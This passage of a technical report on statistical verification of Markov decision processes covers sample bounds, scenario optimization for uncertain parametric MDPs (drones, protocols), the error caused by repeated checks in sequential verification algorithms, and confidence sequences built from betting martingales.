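Here c is an unspecified constant, γ is at least 1/2, and ε is at most 1/√(1 − γ). The number of states appears only inside the logarithm.

With a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1, δ = 0.1, and c set to 1 for illustration, the formula gives about 19,000 samples per state-action pair. If an action can lead to any of the million states, at least 98% of them never appear in the samples for that pair, so the empirical model can describe the transitions very poorly. The model's best policy is still nearly optimal because the errors largely cancel out in the expected next-step values.

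The proof starts with the true optimal value function. Nobody knows this function, but it doesn't depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average over the samples from each pair. The union bound then needs to cover only S·A averages. An error in one step carries over to the next with weight γ, so the total error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one step. This already gives an explicit limit on the difference between the best value in the empirical model and the best true value:

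γ/(1 − γ)² · √( 2·ln(2·S·A/δ) / N )

With γ = 0.9, ten actions and δ = 0.1, keeping this difference below 1 takes about 198,000 samples per state-action pair for 1,000 states and 310,000 for a million states. Values can be as large as 10, so this precision is modest.

The true value of the chosen policy is harder to bound, because that policy and its calculated values depend on the samples. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang remove this dependence one state at a time:

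1. Pick a state and change the empirical model so that a run reaching this state stays there forever and collects a fixed total value u. The values in the changed model no longer depend on the samples taken at this state, so a standard inequality applies to them.
2. If u equals the state's value in the original empirical model, the two models have the same values everywhere. That number depends on the data, so the proof uses a grid of possible values of u, fixed in advance, and applies the union bound to all of them.
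3. The right u lies close to some grid point. Changing u by a small amount changes every value by at most that amount, so the nearest grid point is good enough.

The grid has 1/(1 − γ)² points, or 100 for γ = 0.9, and this number also enters only through the logarithm. Finally, the proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which gives smaller margins when the next states' values vary little. The total discounted reward is bounded, so the values can't vary greatly at every step of a run, and the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ in the number of samples falls to 1/(1 − γ)³.

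The theorem shows in principle how many samples the method needs, but an analyst cannot use it to certify a particular policy because its constant is unspecified. It also depends on discounting, whereas a reachability property has no discount factor γ, so small errors can accumulate over runs of any length.

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) extends the approach to long-run average reward without discounting. It proves that the number of samples needed per pair to plan with an empirical model again grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The bounds replace 1/(1 − γ) with a measure of how much the starting state can affect the total reward. The policies must also work if the real system later differs from the sampled one by up to a chosen amount, which can considerably raise the number of samples needed.

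## Scenario optimization over whole sampled models

The methods so far concern one fixed system whose transition probabilities are unknown, but some systems change from one use to the next. A delivery drone flies in different wind each day, and each day's wind produces a different MDP. Its operator may want to know on what share of days the drone can do its job. Scenario optimization suits such questions. The analyst draws N cases at random, finds a solution that works for all of them, and bounds the probability that the solution fails in a new case.

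*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) applied scenario optimization to MDPs with random parameters. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) simplified the method and corrected an error in it.

Both papers study uncertain parametric MDPs. The transition probabilities in these models are functions of parameters, such as the wind strength in each part of a valley, and the parameter values follow a joint probability distribution. Drawing a value for every parameter produces an ordinary MDP, which a model checker can solve. The analyst must be able to draw from the distribution but needn't know its shape. Drawing the values jointly also rules out combinations that an interval MDP would allow, such as a storm in one part of the valley and calm air right next to it.

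The goal is to bound the satisfaction probability, the probability that a newly drawn MDP meets a requirement. For the drone, the requirement might be that some policy reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9.

### The worst of N draws

Suppose the operator draws 1,000 days, calculates the drone's best success probability on each, and promises the lowest of the 1,000 values. To bound the share of new days that fall below this promise, assume for simplicity that no two days have exactly the same value. Pick a number ε, and consider the worst days that together have probability ε. If at least one draw is among them, the promise is low enough that at most a share ε of new days falls below it. All N draws miss these days with probability (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to a failure budget β gives

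ε = 1 − β^(1/N)

For N = 1,000 and β = 0.001, ε is about 0.0069. With 99.9% confidence, the drone therefore falls short of the promise on at most 0.69% of new days. Solving for N instead gives

N = ln β / ln(1 − ε)

so a violation probability of at most 1% takes 688 draws at 99.9% confidence and 917 at 99.99%.

These formulas don't include the number of states or parameters. Each draw contributes a single number, however large the model is, and the bound depends only on how these numbers rank. The method doesn't estimate transitions separately, so there is no budget to divide among them.

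What does matter is how many numbers the analyst fits to the samples. Here it is only one, the promised value. For a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, scenario theory gives

β = Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N draws. With N = 1,000, β = 0.001 and d = 10, ε rises from 0.0069 to about 0.022, so fitting a policy to the same scenarios that certify it has a price.

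The guaranteed limit depends on which models are sampled. Badings and colleagues tested this on a model of a file-transfer protocol, using the highest expected cost among the sampled models as the upper limit. With 99% confidence, at least 99.54% of new models stay within the limit set by 1,000 samples, and at least 99.95% stay within the limit set by 10,000. But when they repeated the experiment 10,000 times, the larger samples produced higher limits on average, because they contain more extreme models.

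### Samples that violate the requirement

Usually the requirement comes first, and some of the sampled models violate it. If k of N do, Badings and colleagues bound the violation probability by the ε that solves

β/N = Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to k

The right side is the probability of at most k violations in N draws when a new model violates the requirement with probability ε. With 20 violations among 100 draws and β = 0.1, ε is 0.346, so at least 65.4% of new models satisfy the requirement.

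The division by N comes from the proof, which treats the violating samples as discarded constraints. The number of violations is unknown before sampling, so the proof applies a union bound over all N possible values. The original version's bounds for this case were not valid as stated, and the corrected version's bounds are slightly more cautious.

β doesn't need to be divided when the requirement is fixed in advance. Each draw either satisfies the requirement or doesn't, so the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound applies with the whole β. In the example, it certifies about 74% of new models instead of 65.4%. Dividing β is useful when the analyst looks at the sampled values before choosing a threshold, because the resulting bounds hold for every possible threshold at once.

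### Drones and protocols

The drone in the corrected version flies through a valley with obstacles. Its model has about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters, and the requirement is again a safe arrival with probability at least 0.9. Badings and colleagues drew 5,000 weather conditions and checked the model under each, which took 9.5 minutes in total. With all wind directions equally likely, the satisfaction probability is at least 0.906 at 99.99% confidence. Without the division by N, the same data would give a lower bound of about 0.913, so the division makes little difference with thousands of samples.

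We can be 99.99% confident that at least 90.6% of days meet the requirement. On any of those days, the drone can still fail on up to 10% of its flights.

The table shows five standard benchmarks, each with 25,000 draws and uniformly distributed parameters. Each bound of a range holds with 99.99% confidence, so both hold together with at least 99.98% confidence.

| Model | States | Parameters | Satisfaction probability | Seconds per 1,000 draws |
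|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus (2,2) | 272 | 2 | 0.290 to 0.324 | 0.45 |
| brp (16,5) | 1,304 | 4 | 0.284 to 0.318 | 0.34 |
| consensus (4,2) | 22,656 | 4 | 0.072 to 0.092 | 27 |
| nand (25,5) | 865,592 | 2 | 0.206 to 0.237 | 157 |
| crowds (15,7) | 8,364,409 | 2 | 0.420 to 0.456 | 0.17 |

The largest model has about 30,000 times as many states as the smallest, but its range is hardly wider. The width varies with the satisfaction probability, because probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier to estimate than those near 1/2. Model size can still affect computing time, because the model checker has to solve every sampled model. Another technique divides the parameter space into satisfying and violating regions without sampling, but it can't handle more than a few tens of parameters.

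As with the other methods, raising the confidence level changes the bound only slightly. For a smaller version of the nand model, going from 90% to 99.99% confidence lowers the bound on the share of violating models from 0.736 to 0.733. Badings and colleagues report an even smaller reduction for this model, 0.0003, when going from 97.5% to 99.99%. That comparison is misleading because the 97.5% figure is an average over ten data sets, while the 99.99% figure comes from one.

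### A claim about the next draw

This independence from model size requires stronger assumptions and yields a different kind of claim. The draws must be independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the system will face later. A thousand consecutive days of weather records, for example, are not independent draws, because windy days tend to cluster.

The bound also depends on the distribution from which the models are sampled. When Badings and colleagues made northbound wind twice as likely as wind in other directions, the bound for the same drone fell from 0.906 to 0.770. The guarantee does not apply if an operator samples wind conditions from a calm decade and flies in a windy one.

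The claim applies to a newly sampled system, not to a particular existing one. Suppose a manufacturer samples 1,000 network devices, finds that all of them meet a requirement, and concludes that at most 0.69% of new devices will violate it. A hospital that already owns one of these devices can't use this figure to verify it, because that device could be faulty even if all the others tested passed. The hospital needs data from its own device and one of the methods from the earlier sections.

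A Bayesian analyst can apply scenario bounds to a single fixed system by drawing models from a posterior, as Lobo and colleagues do. But the 0.69% is then a posterior probability, so it depends on the prior.

The drone result also assumes that the operator knows each day's parameters before take-off. It requires only that some policy succeeds each day, and that policy can change from day to day. An operator who can't measure the wind in every part of the valley may not know which policy to use.

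### Environments known only from data

In their 2024 work on certifiably robust policies, Schnitzer and colleagues drop the assumption that the analyst knows each sampled model. The analyst can only record runs in each sampled environment, and a single policy has to work in all of them. They divide the environments into a training set for finding the policy and a verification set for certifying it.

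The method learns an interval MDP for each environment in the verification set, which contains the true model with probability at least 1 − γ. It then calculates the policy's lowest success probability over all models in the interval MDP. The lowest of these N lower bounds is the guaranteed performance. The risk is the probability that the policy's true performance in a new environment falls below this guarantee.

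The risk bound can be wrong if some interval MDPs do not contain the true model, which may make their lower bounds too high, or if the sampled environments are unusually easy. The experiments use N = 300 and γ = 0.0001, and allow a total failure probability of δ = 0.01. The probabilities of the two errors combine as follows.

1. Check whether all the lower bounds can be valid together. The environments are independent, so all 300 bounds are valid with probability at least 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 0.970. The remaining 3% is already more than the whole budget of 1%.
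2. Allow one invalid bound. The probability of two or more invalid bounds is at most 0.00044.
3. Compare the guarantee with the true performances. If at most one bound is invalid, at least one of the two worst environments has a valid bound. The lowest of all 300 bounds therefore can't exceed the second-lowest true performance.
4. Apply the scenario bound to the second-lowest true performance. The probability that more than a share ε of new environments falls below it is at most β = (1 − ε)³⁰⁰ + 300 · ε · (1 − ε)²⁹⁹.
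5. Add the two error probabilities with the union bound. Since 0.00044 + β must equal 0.01, β is 0.00956 and ε is about 0.022.

For a general number m of invalid bounds, the equation is

δ = 1 − Σ C(N, i) · γⁱ · (1 − γ)^(N−i) + Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i)

with both sums running over i from 0 to m. The analyst can try every m and keep the one with the smallest ε. This doesn't use up any budget, because the best m depends only on N, γ and δ and not on the data.

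If the analyst knew all 300 environments exactly, ε would be 0.015, so not knowing them raises the risk bound by almost half. A smaller γ removes nearly all of this increase. With γ = 0.000001, all 300 bounds are valid together with probability at least 0.9997, and ε falls to about 0.015. The smaller γ widens the transition intervals only slightly; for the drone model, Hoeffding intervals would become about 10% wider.

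Schnitzer and colleagues report a risk bound of 0.027. Allowing two invalid bounds gives about 0.028, so they probably used that setting. Allowing only one gives a smaller risk bound, so their figure is correct but larger than necessary. The transition intervals are a more serious concern because they are Wilson intervals with continuity correction, whose coverage can fall below the stated confidence level at very small budgets.

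### How close the two-layer bounds came

Schnitzer and colleagues tested six benchmarks with up to a million runs per environment. They used 300 verification environments for each benchmark except Firewire, which had 150. The table compares the guarantee with the policy's true performance in the worst verification environment, which was hidden from the algorithm. The last column shows how often the policy fell short of the guarantee in 1,000 new environments.

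| Benchmark | True worst performance | Guarantee | Risk bound | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Aircraft collision | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Betting game (coins) | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Firewire (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.055 | 0.004 |
| Chain (steps, lower is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.027 | 0.002 |

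With this many runs, the guarantees are very close to the true worst performance. The risk bounds look much looser, at 5 to 14 times the observed risk, mostly because they must hold for 99% of all possible samples. On average, a new environment is worse than the worst of 300 with probability 1/301, or 0.0033, which agrees well with the observed figures. A bound with 99% confidence would be 0.015 even if the environments were known exactly.

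With 99% confidence, the drone's policy succeeds with probability at least 0.71 in at least 97.3% of new environments. The operator can multiply 0.973 by 0.71 because both describe the randomness of a new flight, so a flight on a random new day succeeds with probability at least 0.69. The 99% confidence is not part of this product and applies to the resulting bound.

An operator who finds the guarantee too low can discard the worst few environments and accept more risk. Discarding the five worst raises the risk bound to 0.052, and discarding ten raises it to 0.075. For the drone, the observed risks were 0.023 and 0.057. The operator has to decide how many to discard before seeing the results, or else divide δ by the number of options considered. With three options, this again raises the risk bound only slightly.

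The certificate is valid however the analyst found the policy, as long as the search did not use the verification data. For each benchmark, Schnitzer and colleagues trained one policy by merging the interval MDPs of the training environments and another by reinforcement learning aimed at the worst environment. For the vehicle, the merged-interval policy had a guaranteed success probability of 0.777, while the reinforcement learning policy had 0.0002. In the chain problem, reinforcement learning did better, with a guarantee of 128 expected steps instead of 487. The risk bound was 0.027 in all four cases.

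The lower bound for each environment can come from an interval MDP or from any other method with a known error probability γ, such as an estimate from complete runs.

### Scenario bounds for single transitions

In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) apply scenario bounds to individual transitions instead of whole models. They design controllers for systems such as a satellite that has to dock with another. The system's next position depends on known physics, the control input and random noise with an unknown distribution.

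They divide the continuous space of positions and velocities into regions, and each region becomes a state of an MDP. An action aims at a point, usually the centre of a region, but noise can make the system land elsewhere. To estimate the probability of a transition to a given region, they add each of N noise samples to the target point and count how many results fall inside that region.

The proof shrinks the region until it only just contains the samples that fell inside it, and separately enlarges it until it reaches one more sample. Scenario theory bounds the probability that a new sample lands in each shape. Since the smaller shape lies inside the region and the larger one contains it, these bounds give a lower and an upper limit on the region's probability. The analyst only needs to count the samples that fell inside the region and never has to solve an optimization problem.

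These intervals describe one fixed system, so Badings and colleagues still need a union bound to combine them. The satellite model has 158,125 regions and equally many actions, which makes about 25 billion combinations of an action and a next region. On a regular grid, a transition probability depends only on the next region's position relative to the target point, so there are at most 6,358,270 different probabilities. An overall confidence of 95% requires an error probability of 0.05/6,358,270, or about 7.86 × 10⁻⁹, for each interval. With Hoeffding intervals, splitting the 0.05 over all 25 billion combinations would take 43% more samples.

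The noise has the same distribution for every state-action pair, so the same N noise samples are used for every transition. This makes the intervals dependent on each other, but the union bound does not require independence.

The intervals are wider than necessary when N > 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved in 2024 that each one is a Clopper-Pearson interval with a budget of β/N instead of β. As with a requirement fixed in advance, dividing by N has no benefit because the region is fixed before sampling.

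Badings and colleagues noticed that their intervals are much narrower than Hoeffding intervals when almost all or almost none of the samples fall inside the region, but slightly wider when about half do. The unnecessary division causes the extra width. With 400 of 800 samples inside and β = 10⁻⁹, the half-width is about 0.124 for their interval, 0.116 for Hoeffding's and 0.107 for Clopper-Pearson with the full budget.

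Badings and colleagues weaken the guarantee by setting the probability of reaching a region to zero when no noise sample lands there, which the theorem doesn't justify. With 10,000 samples and the satellite's budget per interval, a region with no hits could still have a probability of about 0.002. If that region contains an obstacle, the calculated lower bound on success leaves out this risk at every step. Treating any leftover probability as failure, as the black-box algorithm by Ashok and colleagues does, gives a valid but smaller lower bound.

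The controller algorithm also works in rounds. If the lower bound on success is below the target but the upper bound is not, the algorithm obtains a larger set of noise samples and recomputes every interval with the same β. The theorem and its 95% confidence level apply only to a single round.

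## Why re-checking as data arrive breaks the stated confidence

Repeating a statistical test as data accumulate raises the risk of a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives figures for trials that compare two equally good treatments. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the investigators test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, the risk rises to 14%. It is 19% with ten tests and 37% with 100, and with unlimited testing a false alarm is certain eventually.

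Using a stricter significance level for each test corrects for this. Five tests at the 1.58% level, or ten at the 1.06% level, keep the overall risk at 5%. Pocock applies the correction to a lymphoma trial with five analyses. By the last analysis, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would be significant in a single test but not at the corrected level of 1.58%.

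### The loop in verification algorithms

Kueffner and colleagues found the same fault in most published algorithms for verifying MDPs with unknown probabilities. Like the 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues, these algorithms work in rounds. In each round, they sample the system, build an interval MDP from all the data so far, and solve it. They stop when the bounds on the value are less than ε apart.

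Most versions use the full failure budget δ again in every round. Their proofs ignore the earlier rounds because the algorithm reports only the last range, but the data determine which round is last. If the algorithm is more likely to stop when its estimates are unusually far off, the reported range is wrong more often than a range from a round chosen in advance.

Kueffner and colleagues name six affected papers. Four are mentioned earlier in this report: the work by Agarwal, Guha and colleagues on long-run averages, the algorithm by Perez and colleagues for temporal logic, the controller method by Badings, Romao and colleagues, and *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. The other two are *Guaranteed Trade-Offs in Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* (2021) and *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes under Limited Sampling Access* (2023). Weininger and Wienhöft,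 who co-wrote the 2026 critique, each co-wrote one of these two. The 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues avoids the fault by halving its budget in every round.

### Robust anytime learning

Suilen and colleagues designed robust anytime learning for systems whose graph is known. In each iteration, the method finds the policy that would do best if every uncertain probability were as favourable as its interval allows, and simulates runs with that policy until the count of some state-action pair or transition has doubled. The user can stop at any moment and get a policy with its worst-case value, or let the algorithm stop when that value meets a required threshold.

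The criticism applies to Hoeffding intervals, one of the two kinds the method offers, because they come with a stated total error probability (0.01 in the experiments) and every iteration uses all of it. Separately, the paper's formula mistakenly divides each interval's half-width, rather than the error probability, by the number of transitions. With seven transitions and 1,000 tries each, the printed formula gives a half-width of 0.007 instead of 0.060.

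The other kind, linearly updating intervals, starts from an interval of almost 0 to 1 and gives it the weight of up to ten imaginary tries. If a transition then occurs in 60 of 100 real tries, the lower end is calculated as if it occurred in none of the imaginary tries, and the upper end as if it occurred in all ten. The new interval is 60/110 to 70/110, about 0.55 to 0.64. When new data fall outside the current interval, the method gives the older information less weight. A cap on that weight lets the method follow a system whose probabilities change. In one experiment, Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities partway through, and only this method found the best policy both before and after the swap.

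These intervals have no confidence level, so they have no failure budget to reuse. Their width shrinks as 1/n, while the typical error of an observed share shrinks only as 1/√n. If the true probability is 0.6, an interval from 100 tries contains it about 63% of the time, but one from a single batch of 10,000 tries contains it only about 7% of the time. Suilen and colleagues instead rely on experiments, in which the policies usually did at least as well as the calculated worst case.

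### A four-state counterexample

Kueffner and colleagues use a four-state system to show that the usual proof cannot be repaired without changing the algorithm. From the initial state, the system moves to a middle state with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The middle state always leads to the goal, so the value is p.

Suppose the algorithm has tried the step from the middle state so rarely that its interval still runs from 0 to 1, while it keeps sampling the step from the initial state. If U is the upper end of the interval for p, the range for the value runs from 0 to U. The algorithm stops when this range is narrower than ε. If ε happens to equal p, it stops exactly when U falls below p, which is also when the range excludes the true value. (The formulas in the paper mix up the two steps in places, but this is the argument they need.)

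The law of the iterated logarithm ensures that this eventually happens. For a fair coin, it says that the share of heads keeps straying from 1/2 by about

√( ln ln n / (2n) )

however long the tossing continues. The half-width of a Hoeffding interval has the same form, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln ln n. With a fixed budget, ln(2/δ) stays the same, while ln ln n grows without limit. The interval therefore misses 1/2 again and again, in both directions. Kueffner and colleagues prove a similar result for every interval that contains the observed share and shrinks at the usual rate, including Clopper-Pearson intervals. With a small enough fixed budget, the probability that such an interval is correct at all sample sizes is zero.

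However, ln ln n grows so slowly that it exceeds ln(2/δ) only when n is larger than e^(2/δ), which is about 500 million for δ = 0.1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for δ = 0.05. Misses can happen much earlier by chance, but the certainty of an eventual miss matters little in practice for small budgets.

The example also depends on a coincidence, because if ε is slightly larger than p, U will usually fall below ε while it is still above p, and the reported range will be correct. A real algorithm would also sample the middle state whenever a run reached it, and a graph search would show that the step from there is certain. Kueffner and colleagues suggest making that step slightly less than certain to rule out the graph search. The example disproves the general argument but does not show how often a typical analysis goes wrong.

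### Which stopping rules cause errors

Stopping once a single Hoeffding interval is narrow enough does not break the stated confidence, because the analyst could have fixed the number of tries beforehand. The interval's half-width depends only on that number, and for δ = 0.1 it reaches 0.05 after 600 tries. The only exception is an interval cut off at 0 or 1, whose width depends slightly on the data.

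A Clopper-Pearson interval is narrowest when the observed share is close to 0 or 1, so a rule that stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough tends to stop early when the share happens to be too extreme. Chen and Chen (2013), in *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion*, point out that Franzén overlooked this problem in an earlier method. Kueffner and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Frey as evidence that Clopper-Pearson intervals with a width-based stop fall short of their stated confidence for some settings.

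Frey also calculated corrections for a similar stopping rule based on the normal approximation. *Tandem-width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Bernoulli Proportion*, by Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues, reproduces them in a table that shows the error level the analyst must use in the formula to keep the actual error at or below 10%, 5% or 1%.

| Target half-width | For 10% | For 5% | For 1% |
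|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.54% | 3.56% | 0.68% |
| 0.05 | 8.59% | 4.33% | 0.83% |
| 0.01 | 9.72% | 4.87% | 0.97% |

The correction almost disappears when the target interval is narrow. Reaching a narrow interval takes many tries, and by then the observed share is close to the true one, so the stopping time is nearly predictable. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) shows that stopping at a target width is valid in the limit of large samples, but this does not give a verifier a guarantee for any particular sample size.

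With several transitions, the stopping time depends on the data even with Hoeffding intervals. Suppose a system must succeed at two steps in a row, with observed shares x and y and the same half-width w for both. The range for the overall success probability runs from (x − w)(y − w) to (x + w)(y + w), so its width is 2w(x + y). The algorithm therefore stops sooner when both shares happen to be too low, because the range is narrower. Adaptive sampling adds another source of error, because a pair with unlucky early outcomes may look unpromising and get few further tries.

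Stopping at a threshold can be worse than stopping at a target width, because the analysis can run for a long time when the system's value is close to the threshold. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a service fails in fewer than 20% of cases. After every test, the engineer computes a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit, and stops if it is below 0.2. This happens after 14 tests without a failure, after 22 with at most one, or after 30 with at most two. If the true failure rate is exactly 20%, these results have probabilities of 4.4%, 4.8% and 4.4%, so each check on its own stays within the 5% limit. But the probability that at least one of the three occurs is 8.6%, and an engineer who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to make a false claim eventually.

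With Hoeffding limits, the engineer would need at least 38 tests without a failure, a result with a probability of 0.02%. These conservative limits help explain why Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the existing Hoeffding-based implementations fail reliably.

Hoeffding limits are least cautious for probabilities near 1/2. If the true failure rate and the threshold are both 50%, and the engineer checks a one-sided 95% Hoeffding limit after every test from the 100th to the 10,000th, the probability of a false claim is roughly 10% rather than at most 5%. Published results based on Hoeffding intervals may still be correct about as often as stated, but their proofs don't establish this. Clopper-Pearson intervals need fewer samples but remove much of the caution, so it is more important to account for repeated checks correctly when using them.

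### A schedule of checks

The simplest repair, suggested earlier for VERACITY, is to compute intervals only at preset numbers of tries and give each of these checks a share of the budget, with the shares adding up to at most δ. The analyst can then stop for any reason, and can also use the overlap of all the intervals so far, which is never wider than the latest one.

The analyst should schedule checks for each state-action pair by the number of times that pair has been tried. Scheduling by rounds is not enough, because a pair's outcomes can affect how many tries it gets in a round. Between checks, the analyst keeps using the interval from the most recent one.

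If there will be at most K checks, each can get δ/K. If the number of checks has no limit, the analyst can use either of the two series that divide a budget among an unknown number of states. Halving gives check i a share of δ/2^i, and the inverse-square series gives it 6δ/(π²i²). The table compares the two for a single transition with δ = 0.1 and a check after every 1,000 tries.

| Check | Share, halving | Share, inverse-square | Half-width, halving | Half-width, inverse-square |
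|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ/2 | δ/1.6 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| 5 | δ/32 | δ/41 | 0.0254 | 0.0259 |
| 10 | δ/1,024 | δ/164 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 100 | δ/10³⁰ | δ/16,449 | 0.0190 | 0.0080 |
| 1,000 | δ/10³⁰¹ | δ/1.6 million | 0.0187 | 0.0029 |

Halving gives checks two to five more of the budget than the inverse-square schedule does, but it gives less to each check from the sixth onwards. At the tenth check, the inverse-square share is about six times as large.

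With evenly spaced checks, halving the share each time never gives an arbitrarily narrow interval, because the logarithm grows as fast as the number of tries, as in the 2019 algorithm. The half-width levels off at about 0.0186 here. With inverse-square shares, the logarithm grows only like 2·ln i, so the half-width goes to zero.

Spacing the checks further apart narrows the interval under either rule. If the number of tries doubles between checks, starting from 1,000, the eleventh check comes at 1,024,000 tries. The half-width is then 0.0023 with halving and 0.0020 with inverse-square shares. Both are smaller than the 0.0029 that inverse-square shares give after a million tries with a check every 1,000. The drawback is that almost half of the data may be unused just before the next check. The interval is then about 1.4 times as wide as a check at that point with the same share would give.

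In a large model, re-checking requires only moderately more tries because the budget per transition is already small. With 1,000 transitions and a total δ of 0.01, the logarithm in the Hoeffding bound for a single check is ln(200,000), or about 12.2. Giving the twentieth check an inverse-square share of the budget adds 6.5 to the logarithm, so the same width takes 53% more tries. If the first check comes after one try and the number of tries doubles between checks, the twentieth comes after 524,288 tries.

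The union bound makes this repair stricter than necessary, because successive checks share much of their data and their errors tend to coincide. For five tests with a total risk of 5%, it allows 1% per test, compared with Pocock's 1.58%. For a single proportion, Chen and Chen start from the union bound over the checks, then calculate the actual error probability of the whole stopping plan so that they can relax the risk limits for each check as far as possible. One of their example plans, for a margin of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, has seven checks between 59 and 403 tries, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 tries for a single check. This calculation is impractical for a model with thousands of transitions and adaptive sampling, but martingale methods can exploit the overlap between checks without it.

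## Confidence sequences for models that keep learning

With scheduled checks, new data have no effect until the next check. A confidence sequence gives a valid interval after every sample. The analyst can look at it at any time and stop for any reason, and the total error probability is still at most δ.

Its definition contains the same elements as that of an ordinary confidence interval, in a different order. If Cₙ is the interval after n samples and p is the true probability, the two guarantees are:

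confidence interval: for every n, P(p lies in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ

confidence sequence: P(for every n, p lies in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ

The key difference, according to *Confidence Horizons* (2026), is that "for every n" is now inside the probability statement. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. It also proves that the second guarantee is equivalent to being correct with probability 1 − δ at whatever moment the analyst stops, even if the data determine that moment.

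### A gambler who bets against a probability

Many modern confidence sequences come from a betting game. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops this approach in detail. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and q is a candidate for p. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and predicts a probability u of heads before each toss. Heads multiplies the wealth by u/q, and tails multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q).

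If q is the true probability, the average factor is

q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = u + (1 − u) = 1

The game is then fair, so no prediction can make the gambler richer on average. The gambler's wealth is a test martingale, meaning a process that starts at 1, never becomes negative and keeps the same expected value at every step. If q is wrong, a gambler whose predictions are closer to the truth than q tends to get rich.

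For example, suppose the candidate is q = 0.5 and the gambler always predicts 0.6. Each head multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8. After 60 heads in 100 tosses the wealth is about 7.5, and after 120 heads in 200 tosses it is about 56.

Ville's inequality, which dates from the 1930s, applies to a gambler who starts a fair game with a wealth of 1 and can't go into debt. The probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, or after n tosses at the latest. The expected final wealth is still 1. If the gambler reaches 1/δ with probability P, this outcome contributes at least P/δ to the expected wealth, so P/δ is at most 1 and P is at most δ. This holds for every n, so the bound also holds when the number of tosses is unlimited.

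To get a confidence sequence, the gambler plays one game against each candidate q between 0 and 1, and a candidate is removed for good when the gambler's wealth in its game reaches 1/δ. The remaining candidates form the current interval. There are infinitely many games, but δ doesn't have to be divided among them, because only one candidate is the true probability and the interval is wrong only if the gambler wins that candidate's game.

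Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat any outcome X between 0 and 1, not just heads and tails. Their gambler bets against a candidate mean m by picking a stake λ before each outcome, which then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(X − m). They prove that every test martingale for an unknown mean has this form. Confidence sequences based on Hoeffding's inequality use games that are slightly unfair to the gambler. These sequences are still valid, but the wealth grows more slowly, so ruling out a wrong candidate takes more data.

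### The interval after each toss

The gambler doesn't know p and has to learn it from the tosses. A simple rule is to predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. The first prediction is then 1/2, and later ones approach the observed share. With this rule, the wealth against q after n tosses is

1 / ( (n + 1) · C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ )

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tosses land heads. The last three factors in the denominator give the probability of exactly k heads if q is true. A candidate therefore survives as long as this probability is above δ/(n + 1).

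The table shows the surviving candidates for δ = 0.1 when 40% of the tosses land heads, leaving aside any that were removed earlier. The last column shows a Clopper-Pearson interval for an analyst who looks only once.

| Tosses | Heads | Confidence sequence | One-time Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.094 to 0.779 | 0.150 to 0.696 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.263 to 0.548 | 0.318 to 0.487 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.349 to 0.452 | 0.374 to 0.426 |
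| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.382 to 0.418 | 0.392 to 0.408 |

After 1,000 tosses, the confidence sequence is about twice as wide as the one-time interval. But with probability at least 90%, its intervals are all correct at once, both in the table's four rows and in the rows the table leaves out.

Under the gambler's rule with δ = 0.05, the engineer in the previous section needs 29 tests without a failure, instead of 14, to show that the service fails in fewer than 20% of cases. The probability of ever making a false claim is then at most 5%, even if the engineer checks after every test and never stops testing.

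### The price in width

An analyst could also get a confidence sequence by applying the union bound to every sample size. With Hoeffding intervals and inverse-square shares of the budget, the half-width is

√( (2·ln n + ln(π²/(3δ))) / (2n) )

Howard and colleagues replace the logarithm with a much slower function. They divide time into periods, each twice as long as the last, and apply the union bound only to the periods. Within each period, Ville's inequality covers every sample size at once. For a coin, their formula gives a half-width of

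0.85 · √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72·ln(10.4/δ)) / n )

No confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate than this in general, because of the law of the iterated logarithm.

The table compares half-widths at δ = 0.1 for a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. Each figure is a multiple of the half-width of a one-time Hoeffding interval.

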